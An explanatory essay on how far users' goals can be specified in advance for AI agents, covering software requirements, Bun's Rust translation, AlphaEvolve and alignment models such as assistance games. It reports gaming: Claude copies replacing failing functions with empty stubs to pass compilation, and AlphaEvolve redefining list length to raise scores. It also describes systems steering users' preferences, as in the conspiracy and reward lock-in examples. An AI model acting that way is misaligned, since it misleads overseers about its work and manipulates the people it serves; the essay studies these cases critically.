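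Questions can also make someone decide sooner, but a notice period the clinic owner chose on the first day might have been a guess. An agent should therefore accept "I haven't decided" and record it under open questions, as Anthropic's example does with the loss adjusters. Otherwise, guesses will make the specification look complete.

A question can also influence the clinic owner, since "Would you like a waiting list?" is as much a suggestion as the button was. An agent that can think of 200 possible features will make many more suggestions than a human analyst would have time for. At a minute each, 200 questions would take the owner more than three hours, and by the end she might agree to features she doesn't want.

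Companies that use spec-driven development could collect better evidence on how many of the requirements an agent can obtain by asking. Anthropic advises them to count the changes people make to an intent file after work on the detailed specification has started. If they also recorded the reason for each change, they could see how often the agent failed to ask about something people knew, and how often people answered and later wanted something else.

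## Which goals can be fully stated in advance?

Some requests can be fully stated in advance. A programmer who asks for a function that finds the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers won't see a correct one and realise she wanted something else. The clinic owner did change her mind when she saw her booking page, and no list of questions beforehand would have prevented all of those changes.

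Meir Lehman, who studied how software changes after its release, divided programs into three types in 1980. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) explains that a formal specification completely defines what one of these, the *S-type*, must do. Lehman's examples include finding the lowest common multiple and solving the eight queens puzzle, in which eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none can attack another.

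A *P-type* program solves a real-world problem approximately. Chess, for example, has exact rules and an exact procedure for finding the best move, which is to work through every possible continuation of the game. There are too many continuations for that to be practical, so a chess program takes shortcuts, and people judge them by how well the program plays.

An *E-type* program takes over part of a human activity, such as managing warehouse stock, and changes that activity. Lehman and Ramil observe in *Software Evolution* (2003) that developing, installing and using a system all alter the setting it was meant for. The clinic's booking page is E-type because it made midnight bookings possible.

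### Why a specification can settle only one type

In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) use the term "don't care" for any property that an S-type specification omits. Such a property may be present or absent "at the programmer's whim". In Ram and colleagues' terms, every omitted detail is underconstrained. The clinic owner's request didn't mention Sundays, but she cared about them, so the page she rejected on sight would have passed a check against her request.

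A specification can't settle whether an E-type program is good, because users judge the program by its results. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's paper, quotes his remark that such a program may be "formally correct but useless". It may also violate its specification and still satisfy everyone. With a chess program, by contrast, the rules of chess determine whether its moves are legal, but people can judge whether it plays well enough only from its games.

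The boundaries between the types are loose. Lehman later absorbed the P-type into the other two, and Lehman and Ramil admitted that the remaining types still needed more precise definitions. A program can also change type through use. A function that sorts the clinic's free slots by time is S-type while the programmer is testing it. Once patients choose from the list, they may all take the first slot they see, and the owner may then want a different order.

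Lehman also claimed that a programmer can always divide a larger program into modules until every module is S-type. Each person writing a module then gets an exact assignment, but the division doesn't help the owner decide on a notice period. Somebody has to put a number into the specification of the module that handles cancellations, and a module that follows the specification will be correct whatever the number is.

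### Translating half a million lines

A large program can come close to the S-type if it already exists. Bun runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

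Sumner wanted the new program to behave as much like the old one as possible. He had two records of the old program's behaviour, its Zig code and Bun's test suite. After one copy of Claude had translated a Zig file, two others looked for places where the translation differed from the original. The test suite was written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner adopted the translation only after every test had passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

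The tests still missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or features that the translation broke, all of which his team has fixed. In one, Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version had ignored the extra byte, so the team made the Rust version do the same. In another, a placeholder value reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Nobody had to ask users what they wanted in either case. The old program was a better specification than any document because its behavior covered cases that the tests' writers had never thought of.

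Even so, Sumner had decisions to make before and during the work. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the old code's structure instead of adopting the usual Rust style. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to write common Zig patterns in Rust, and the results went into a written guide. Claude then compiled a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory, information that Rust requires and the Zig code had often left implicit. These decisions were about how to make the program and had little to do with what its users would get.

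One of Sumner's instructions did go wrong in a familiar way, by leaving out something he obviously wanted. He asked for all the parts of the program to compile, which means to pass the compiler's checks, but didn't say that the functions also had to work, so some copies of Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The problem went away a few hours after he gave the reviewing copies a stricter rule about workarounds.

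The old program was also an imperfect guide because Sumner didn't want everything it did. Claude translated at least one old mistake, an index that was off by one. One test required Bun to report an error when it read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version used less memory and could read the data, so it failed the test even though its behaviour was better. A person had to recognise that Bun's developers had written the test to make sure such data didn't crash the program, and that the error itself wasn't necessary.

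Sumner has an interest in the story, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But people outside the company could check that the translation was in use. In July, Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to the new version, which is close to a complete test of success for a translation.

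### One prompt for a conjecture

A mathematician can often state an open problem completely in a few lines, even though there is no earlier solution to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The results included solutions or progress on 372 of them.

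A single prompt can be enough because a precise conjecture determines what counts as a proof. Every step must follow from what mathematicians have already established, and the last step must be the conjecture or its negation. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Any competent reader could have found that error without knowing why OpenAI had chosen the problem. A clearly stated problem can still be too hard, so the model's failure on most of the 4,000 problems does not suggest that they were badly stated.

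Proof-checking programs make judging a proof even more mechanical, but someone first has to translate the conjecture into the program's formal language. If the translation mistakenly counts 1 as a prime number, the program may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A mathematician may also want more than a proof. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that mathematicians value explanation, and that an opaque thousand-line program adds little to anyone's understanding. "Prove this" is easy to state in full, but "help me see why this is true" is much harder, because people differ in what they find illuminating and may not know what that is until they read it.

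### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Participants in Bäuerle and colleagues' study often had to restate their mathematical goals, which is surprising if such goals are so easy to state. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe spent three months using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, on research problems they chose themselves. They ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on what they found.

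AlphaEvolve improves a program by having language models propose changes to it, scoring each new version and building on the better ones. The user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, an initial program, which is usually a naive solution, and an evaluation function, which is code that scores every candidate and which AlphaEvolve can't alter. The description resembles the prompt that OpenAI's model received, but that model received nothing equivalent to the evaluation function. To write this function, the user has to turn "solve this" into a number that rises as solutions improve.

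Even a simple goal can be hard to state fully in advance. The *kissing number* problem is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. (With coins on a table, the answer is six.) Specialists at Google DeepMind wanted AlphaEvolve to find the best arrangement, but they found that it did poorly when they asked for one directly. It did better at the same goal when they asked for a program that would search for arrangements within a time limit, which let AlphaEvolve improve the arrangement and the search method together.

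Bäuerle and colleagues call this work *intentmaking*, which they define as discovering, framing and refining the specification of a problem by interacting with an AI system. They see it as a version of Schön's reflection-in-action for materials that behave unpredictably. Users alternate between intentmaking and *sensemaking*, which is interpreting what the system returns.

In one example of this refining, a participant wanted to cover every part of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane divides a space in two, as a straight line divides a sheet of paper. AlphaEvolve quickly found the easy solutions and then got stuck. A member of the research team explained that the score did not show whether it was getting closer. The participant asked whether a score of 5.1 could mean six hyperplanes that were nearly down to five. The team member suggested that five hyperplanes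 covering almost everything should score better than six that each covered a sixth. The participant objected that covering 99 percent is a very different problem from covering 100 percent, and the team member proposed a heavy penalty for anything left uncovered.

The participant's goal throughout the conversation was complete coverage with fewer hyperplanes, and the objection about 99 percent shows how firmly they held it. They lacked a way to rank failures, which mathematicians don't normally need. A person who receives a proof can simply say that it is wrong, but AlphaEvolve needs a way to select which of two wrong answers to build on.

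### What the reward hacks exposed

A *reward hack* raises the score without bringing the user closer to what they want. AlphaEvolve produced one program that defined its own type of list and changed what the list's "length" meant. One participant said that when the system seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. Google DeepMind had added a second AI system to look for known loopholes before each experiment, but new ones kept appearing during the search.

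Each hack reveals a condition that the mathematician already intended but the evaluation function left out. Anybody would have said on the first day, if asked, that the length of a list is the number of things in it. Like the clinic's double bookings, these omissions are communication gaps that are difficult to foresee, so "intentmaking" is a slightly misleading name for closing them.

Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learning. In *domain experimentation*, users learn about the mathematics. In *instrument experimentation*, they learn how AlphaEvolve behaves. The penalty for uncovered parts is mostly an example of instrument experimentation. A branch of good solutions that share a new idea is an example of domain experimentation, and it may well lead a mathematician to ask a new question. But someone can learn a great deal about a problem or a tool without changing what they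 want.

A few remarks suggest that some wishes formed or surfaced during the work. One participant left an experiment running to see "whether simpler ones might emerge", which suggests a preference for simple solutions that the score may not have included. Another deliberately put little thought into the first request because it was easier to correct the system's guess. Bäuerle and colleagues logged every experiment, but they don't report how many restarts came from a new mathematical idea, a loophole or a new goal, so the total of 2,300 doesn't measure how often these mathematicians changed their minds about what they wanted. The total may also be higher than it would be elsewhere, because the participants faced no strict limits on computing costs and could try things instead of thinking them through.

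Bäuerle and colleagues are inconsistent about how widely their argument applies. They introduce intentmaking by contrast with coding agents, whose users' intent is "largely known" and only needs communicating. In the discussion, they extend the idea to modern software engineering and say that developers rarely work from complete specifications and continuously refine their goals. The two claims are compatible if the first refers to short, well-defined coding tasks and the second to long projects. But Bäuerle and colleagues didn't study software developers, and session records can't yet show how often developers refine a goal rather than repeat it.

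### The knowable and the discoverable

Weber and colleagues' exam-grading system produced a student report that met its specification but was still wrong. They divide requirements into two "regimes", which they describe as ends of a spectrum. *Knowable* requirements can go into a specification and tests before anyone writes code. *Discoverable* ones become clear only when somebody reacts to a working version.

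Their best example of a requirement that can be known in advance dates from the first day. The system uses an AI model to suggest a score for each answer, and the developer wrote that no score should count until a teacher had explicitly accepted or changed it. That sentence became an acceptance criterion and then, almost word for word, an automated test. She could state it so early because her duty as a lecturer to be able to defend every grade existed before the software did.

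They consider *refactoring* (reorganising code without changing what it does) the clearest case of a goal that can be fully stated in advance. In an example similar to Bun's translation but smaller, the developer's AI assistant split a 2,434-line file into seven modules, and 492 tests checked that the program still behaved as before.

Other incidents don't fit either regime very well. At one point, changes to one exam showed up in another because the system was built on the assumption that no two exams would use the same label for a question. Several hundred tests missed the fault, and a person using the program noticed it. Discoverable requirements also come to light through use, but a teacher doesn't need a working version to know that she wants her exams kept apart. Neither regime clearly covers a requirement that was known all along but surfaced late, as the clinic's double bookings did.

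Weber and colleagues advise first deciding whether each requirement is knowable or discoverable. Their student report shows how difficult that is. It had acceptance criteria before the assistant built it, so the developer had evidently treated it as knowable. If people can sort requirements only after seeing which ones went wrong, the distinction can only explain failures after they happen.

The evidence comes from a single developer, who is also the paper's first author. The incidents are those that changed the working process or that the tests missed, so requirements she stated correctly and never thought about again are under-represented. By July 2026 the project had 62 user stories, short descriptions of what a user should be able to do, but Weber and colleagues don't report how many belonged to each regime. A second application went more smoothly, but the same person built it with the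 same assistant.

### Four conditions that favour stating a goal first

The cases suggest four conditions to look for before the work starts: an existing reference, a formal test of success, a familiar kind of product and stable use. Because the conditions come from these cases, the cases can't also confirm them, but they can show where each condition fails.

| Goal | Existing reference | Formal test of success | Familiar kind of product | Stable use |
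|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate Bun into Rust | The old program | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Prove a precise conjecture | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find a better construction with AlphaEvolve | None | Only a score that stands in for the goal | The problem is, the tool isn't | Yes |
| Report grades to students | None | Only for the wrong requirement | No | Not yet in use |
| Take bookings at the clinic | The paper diary, in part | None | Yes | No |

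A goal doesn't have to meet all four conditions. A conjecture has no reference, but its formal test makes up for that. Bun's test suite had gaps, and the old program filled most of them.

An existing reference is probably the most useful of the four for ordinary work, because people can consult it about things they never thought to mention. If the clinic owner were replacing one booking page with another, "make it work like the old one" would cover Sundays, patients' names and double bookings. Her paper diary could have settled what to do about Sundays, but not about midnight bookings. A reference also can't show which of its features people would like removed, so Sumner had to add that he wanted Bun as it was, without the crashes.

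A formal test fully states a goal only when passing it is all that people want. Someone who asks for a proof wants a valid proof of the right statement. But a high score from AlphaEvolve was not what the mathematicians wanted, and passing tests was not the goal of the grading system. Adding more tests doesn't make passing them the same as meeting the goal. The grading system's document preview passed every test, then showed a security error in a real browser.

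Familiarity with a task helps people state their goals in advance less than it seems to. When the developer of the grading system first moved it from her own computer to a server, she ran into four problems, including a damaged password and a missing component. She wrote down the solutions, and installing the system now takes about half an hour. Experience does turn surprises into a list of questions to ask in advance, but people may not be able to answer them yet. The clinic owner may still need to see a month of empty slots before deciding how to handle late cancellations.

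A stable pattern of use can change within hours. While reorganising the grading system, the developer proposed putting the scoring rules in one place. The assistant advised against it as over-engineering for such a limited system. She agreed and approved a specification in which each screen kept its own copy of the rules. This was adequate for how she used the system that morning. In the afternoon she added a second way of grading, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results. By that night the rules were in one place.

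The goals for a compiler also change, but more slowly. Lehman and Ramil class compilers as S-type because they now generally have formal specifications, yet a compiler has to change whenever its language does. A goal stated in advance only has to hold for as long as people use the result, so goals for short-lived work are easier to state in full. The clinic owner could probably specify everything she needs from a sign-up form for a single Saturday of flu vaccinations, because her patients won't have time to form new habits around it.

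## What do alignment proposals assume about human intent, and what if it is incomplete?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most goals people give these systems are harder to state than the requirements for a one-Saturday sign-up form, so it matters how much each alignment proposal requires people to know about what they want in advance. This varies widely, and one of the best-known proposals requires very little.

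### What the person has to supply

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system *intent aligned* if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". The definition covers what the system aims at, not how well it succeeds. An agent that leaves Sundays open because it misunderstood the clinic owner can still be intent aligned.

Intent alignment therefore doesn't require a complete specification, or even an owner who has decided what she wants. If she has no view on notice periods, an aligned agent can ask her, or build the page so that the number is easy to change, because she would presumably want that.

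The difficulty is in the word "want". On the first day, the owner didn't want any particular notice period, so the agent had no answer to find. And if she would come to like whichever page she saw first, anything an agent built while sincerely trying to give her what she wants would count as a success. Christiano accepts that the phrase needs clarifying and treats this as part of the remaining work.

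Learning from human comparisons requires people to judge results instead of describing them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a method in which three processes run side by side. A program tries out its current behaviour, people compare pairs of short segments of that behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts a formula for scoring behaviour, called a reward function, to fit their choices. The program then learns to score well.

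This suits people who know what they want when they see it. But developers usually fit one fixed reward function to all the choices, which works only if the choices come from one fixed standard. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. Suppose the clinic owner repeatedly compares a strict cancellation page with a lenient one. At first she prefers the strict page 20 percent of the time, but after some weeks of empty slots she prefers it 80 percent of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of early and late comparisons, she chose the strict page half the time overall, so the model gives both pages the same score, as if she had been indifferent throughout.

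Other proposals would have developers prove mathematically that a system satisfies a formal specification. Somebody then has to state the property to be proved exactly and in advance, but it can be much narrower than everything the person wants. The clinic owner could say on the first day that no patient may see another patient's name, and a proof of that would be valuable whatever she later decided about cancellations. The proof would mislead people only if they took it to show that the page was what she wanted. The SHOLIS specification, for instance, had errors in its requirements despite a proof that it was consistent.

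### OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach" and says the company describes this faithfulness as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.

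Under that description, something must matter to the person, but they don't need a list of requirements. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people intend and prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one and reports that the model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or when it sees a new opportunity they might want. At the clinic, the waiting list would be such an opportunity.

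OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists misunderstanding the task among the risks. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes things. That is a communication gap, since the user would have objected at once if the assistant had asked. The 2026 version also covers the harder case of people who haven't yet thought about the question.

It is less clear how well the guidance works in difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when the right answer is in doubt. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

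### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem of helping someone with an unknown goal a precise form. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It has two players, a person **H** and a machine **R**, and consists of:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set of actions for each player, A^H and A^R
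- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) that gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible goals, each represented by a fixed parameter θ
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and goals
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The game starts with a state and a goal, θ, drawn at random from a distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. In each round, both see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward. The machine also sees the person's action and uses it to update its estimate of θ. Because the players share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, so neither behaviour has to be programmed separately.

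Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the machine always have an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the machine's current beliefs about θ. They also show that a person who does what would be best without the machine often teaches it badly.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the machine watches. Then the machine makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the machine initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and the person's θ is 0.52.

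Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A machine that expects her to work this way would infer only that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, and the machine infers that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 from the machine's.

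She can send this signal only because she knows her θ is 0.52. Someone who hasn't yet worked out which item she needs might also make one of each, and the machine would infer that she is nearly indifferent. If she later found that paperclips were worth 0.9 to her, the 50 of each would still be worth 50, but 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. In Ram and colleagues' taxonomy, the machine would have treated an indeterminate goal as an underconstrained one.

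### The price of a question and of a prototype

A smaller example shows how this assumption affects the machine's choices. The clinic's agent can build either of two cancellation pages, each equally likely to be the right one. The penalty is 10 for building the wrong page, 0.1 for asking a question and 1 for building a prototype. The prototype is decisive, meaning that the owner will know which page she wants once she has tried it.

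| What the agent does | Expected cost if the owner knows | Expected cost if she is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Builds one page at once | 5 | 5 |
| Asks, then builds | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Shows a prototype, then builds | 1 | 1 |
| Asks, and shows a prototype only if she says she is undecided | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If the owner knows which page she wants, asking her removes the whole expected loss of 5 for 0.1. If she doesn't know, asking doesn't reduce the loss, but the prototype removes it for 1. In a standard assistance game the owner always knows, so the machine would never have a reason to choose the prototype.

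Asking first and then showing a prototype if necessary relies on undecided owners saying that they are undecided. If they do, and the probability that an owner knows what she wants is k, this policy costs 1.1 − k on average, which is less than going straight to a prototype whenever k is above 0.1. If undecided owners guess instead, the agent builds whatever they guessed and is wrong half the time. The average cost is then 0.1 + 5(1 − k), and asking beats the prototype only when k is above 0.82. When an owner is as likely to know as not, saying "I haven't decided" instead of guessing reduces the average cost from 2.6 to 0.6.

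All these figures depend on the assumption that one of the two pages is right for her before she sees either. Suppose instead that she would come to prefer whichever page the agent showed her first. Neither page would then mean a loss of 10 by the standard she ends up with, and an agent optimizing only for that standard could skip both the question and the prototype and build whichever page was easier to build.

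### A person who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps the assumption that the person's goal is fixed but drops the assumption that they know it. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem about learning by trial, named after slot machines. Someone repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", whose average rewards they don't know. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, the machine decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward.

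The clinic owner might likewise try a different notice period each week. She sees how much trouble each one causes, but the agent sees only which one she asks for next.

A person who already knows the best arm is easy to help, even if they sometimes ask for another by mistake. The machine can pull the arm they have requested most often. Its expected *regret*, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. No strategy can guarantee this if the person is still learning which arm is best, because for some rewards the expected regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

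Following the most frequent request can also fail permanently with a learner. The owner might try 24 hours' notice in a week when three patients have good reasons for cancelling late, then go back to having no rule and keep asking for that. The agent would treat her repeated requests as a settled preference, and neither of them would try 24 hours again. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with positive probability. They also prove that if the person most often asks for whatever has worked best so far, a machine can avoid this failure by continuing to try every option at a decreasing rate and otherwise following the person's most common request.

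They then tested trained machines by having them help simulated people with a four-armed bandit problem. Each of the 50 rounds paid 0 or 1. The table shows how much the machine's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chose | Machine modelled their learning correctly | Machine assumed they already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeated a success, switched after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
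| Each arm as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favoured arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help in every case but one. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in the bottom row of the correct-model column to their approximate training method. A machine that modeled how a person learns incorrectly could also do harm. A machine trained to help the almost perfect chooser made most of the other choosers worse off.

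The second row of the table is the most surprising. On her own, a person who repeats successes and abandons failures never settles on the best arm. But the machine can tell from each request whether the last pull succeeded, and with that information it can in theory do as well as the best possible learner. By the same logic, an owner who complains as soon as something annoys her may be easier to help than a more thoughtful one who keeps her reactions to herself.

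Chan and colleagues' study involved no real people, and the reward for each arm depended only on the arm, not on what had happened before. Their model fits discovery well, because the best notice period already exists and only has to be found, but it leaves out influence, because pulling an arm never changes how much the person likes it. They call for research on how people actually learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, a 2020 paper that cites their work, addresses the related problem of inferring what people prefer while they are still learning.

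### A machine that can change the goal

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, removed the fixed goal as well. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the original assistance game. In the new model, θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how they judge results. The machine's action at time t helps determine both the next state of the world and the next θ:

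T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

A person can score the same result differently at different times, so someone has to decide which version of the person should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues show the problems with two natural answers, using the example of Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories.

One answer is to score each step by how Bob feels at that moment. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, so it scores −100, but it changes him, and each later one scores +100, for a total of +800 over ten steps. With more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to using this scoring rule, because each click reflects what the user likes at the time.

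The other answer is to score everything by Bob's initial standards. The system can still have a reason to influence him. The best policy is to leave Bob alone if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he starts out as a believer, it is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, which keeps him a believer, although he would lose interest if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They compare it to a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking at the start and then encourages them, even though the patient would have come to question them. Under one interpretation, standard reward learning, in which developers first learn a reward function and then train a system to maximise it, has this flaw.

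They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. By this definition, the clinic's waiting list creates no ambiguity. The owner didn't mind either way on the first day and liked the list once she had seen it, so offering one is among the best policies by both standards. A fee for late cancellations could create ambiguity. She might refuse it on principle at the start, but if the page charged one anyway, she might get used to the income and object to removing it. No policy would then be best by both her earlier and later standards.

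Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose standards count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. They doubt there is a simple solution but are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do so, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

The mathematics also can't distinguish discovery from influence. Whether an owner learns from a month of empty slots or is talked into something by a page, the model shows only a change in θ. Carroll and colleagues found that telling a different story about the same formal model can make the machine's influence seem welcome. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the model, such as whether owners who saw other pages came to want the same thing.

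A company can remove some motives for influencing users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. But the system changed Bob because it was maximising his approval, not because anyone was selling him something.

### Filling gaps from outside the request

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. Economists accept that no contract can cover everything, because some events are too unlikely to be worth discussing and nobody thinks of others. Workers cope because law, custom and shared norms supply the missing terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot whose reward function counts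 only boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI systems that can find and apply such implied terms. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show that this works. At the clinic, such a system might infer from custom that a day's notice is reasonable, but that would be only a starting point, since the owner might find after a month that it didn't suit her patients. Contracts can also deal with this problem by specifying who decides matters they don't cover and how the parties can renegotiate.

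Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues make a broader criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people value and why, and that some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. They don't consider it irrational if a person can't rank two options even after careful thought. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that fit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected agree on those standards.

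This proposal requires less of the individual user. A good assistant can keep patients' details private, admit uncertainty and avoid pushing features on people, even if the clinic owner hasn't thought about these things. Patients would also get a say in how the page affects them, which they don't if the owner's preferences are the only target. But the agent couldn't learn from any professional standard whether this owner would be happier with 24 hours' notice or 48. The proposal also moves part of the problem to the people who negotiate the standards. They may not know what they want from a new kind of assistant until they have had experience with one, and they may want different things.

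The new Model Spec has moved somewhat toward both papers' positions. Newsroom America reports that it has the model follow relevant social norms by default, and that its value of "care" covers professional norms and the circumstances of the people affected. Human intent is still the foundation, so norms mostly guide the model where the user hasn't said otherwise.

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, are less concerned with what the target should be and more with when people and systems settle it. They divide alignment during use into three parts, with the example of someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app:

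- *Specification alignment* is agreeing on what the AI should produce. The assistant might reply that it will write a web app in which users can add and delete items.
- *Process alignment* is agreeing on how the AI should produce it. The assistant might say which software libraries it will use.
- *Evaluation alignment* is helping the user check and understand the result, for instance by running the app in a safe test environment.

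The specification doesn't have to be complete at the start, because a user who isn't satisfied repeats the cycle. Specification alignment can also include teaching users what the AI can do.

Terry and colleagues describe evaluation as checking whether the output meets the user's objective. Studies of criteria drift suggest that evaluation can also change the objective. If so, needing a second cycle doesn't necessarily mean that specification alignment failed in the first. The owner may have agreed to exactly the page she wanted at the time, and the agent may have built it.

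### Could a capable AI predict the answer?

A natural reply is that an AI with enough knowledge of people could predict what the owner would want once she saw the result, and build that in the first place. She then wouldn't need to know her goal in advance.

In the example of the two cancellation pages, an AI that predicts correctly with probability p has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). If p is above 0.9, that is less than the cost of showing an undecided owner a prototype. If p is above 0.99, it is also less than the cost of asking an owner who already knows. Better prediction should therefore make many questions and prototypes unnecessary. Agents already rely on prediction for small choices, such as the shade of a button.

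Current systems aren't close to that for a whole project. For example, Kim and colleagues' simulated users often asked for work that the real users had never requested. But AI models are improving quickly, so the case against prediction shouldn't rest on this year's error rates.

The reply is strongest for discovery. If the owner would settle on about 24 hours whatever page she started with, the AI has one answer to predict, and knowledge of similar clinics might be enough to find it. The AI could learn that answer before she does without changing it.

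When preferences form along the way, the AI would have to predict what the user would want after each route she might take. Suppose it could show her any three of ten versions, one after another. That allows 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences, before counting differences in how it describes each version or how long she uses it. If many of these sequences lead to different preferences, even an AI that perfectly predicted the result of each one would still need a reason to choose one over the others.

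The AI could choose the route its owner would be happiest with at the end, but that kind of rule turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant instead soothes her worries about health, and she ends up truly satisfied with fast food. An assistant that chose by perfectly predicting her satisfaction would have recommended exactly that. The AI could instead choose the route its owner would approve of now if someone described it to her. This respects her present judgement, but it requires her to judge in advance the kind of experience that might change her mind, and it risks locking in her current preferences.

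Telling her the prediction doesn't avoid the problem, because "You'll want a waiting list once you've seen one" is also a suggestion. People in choice-blindness experiments have defended choices they never made, so if she agrees, the AI may have predicted her wish or caused it.

OpenAI's new Model Spec says that a model shouldn't treat its guess about what a user would eventually decide as a decision already made. In the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model should still consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It may raise these things and help the user reflect. For example, it can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email, but the user still chooses whether to send it. The passage warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its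 own.

This is a sensible limit on decisions that matter to the user, but an agent can't apply it to everything. Even a booking page involves hundreds of choices that nobody will make explicitly, and the agent has to act on a prediction about each. It can still avoid presenting those predictions as the user's decisions. For example, it can say "I assumed 24 hours" instead of "as you requested, 24 hours", which leaves the matter open.

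Checking the predictions is hard for the same reason that making them is. The owner can't say whether a prediction of her reaction is right until she has seen the page. Afterwards, she can report her reaction only to that page, and nobody can observe how she would have reacted if she had started with a different one.

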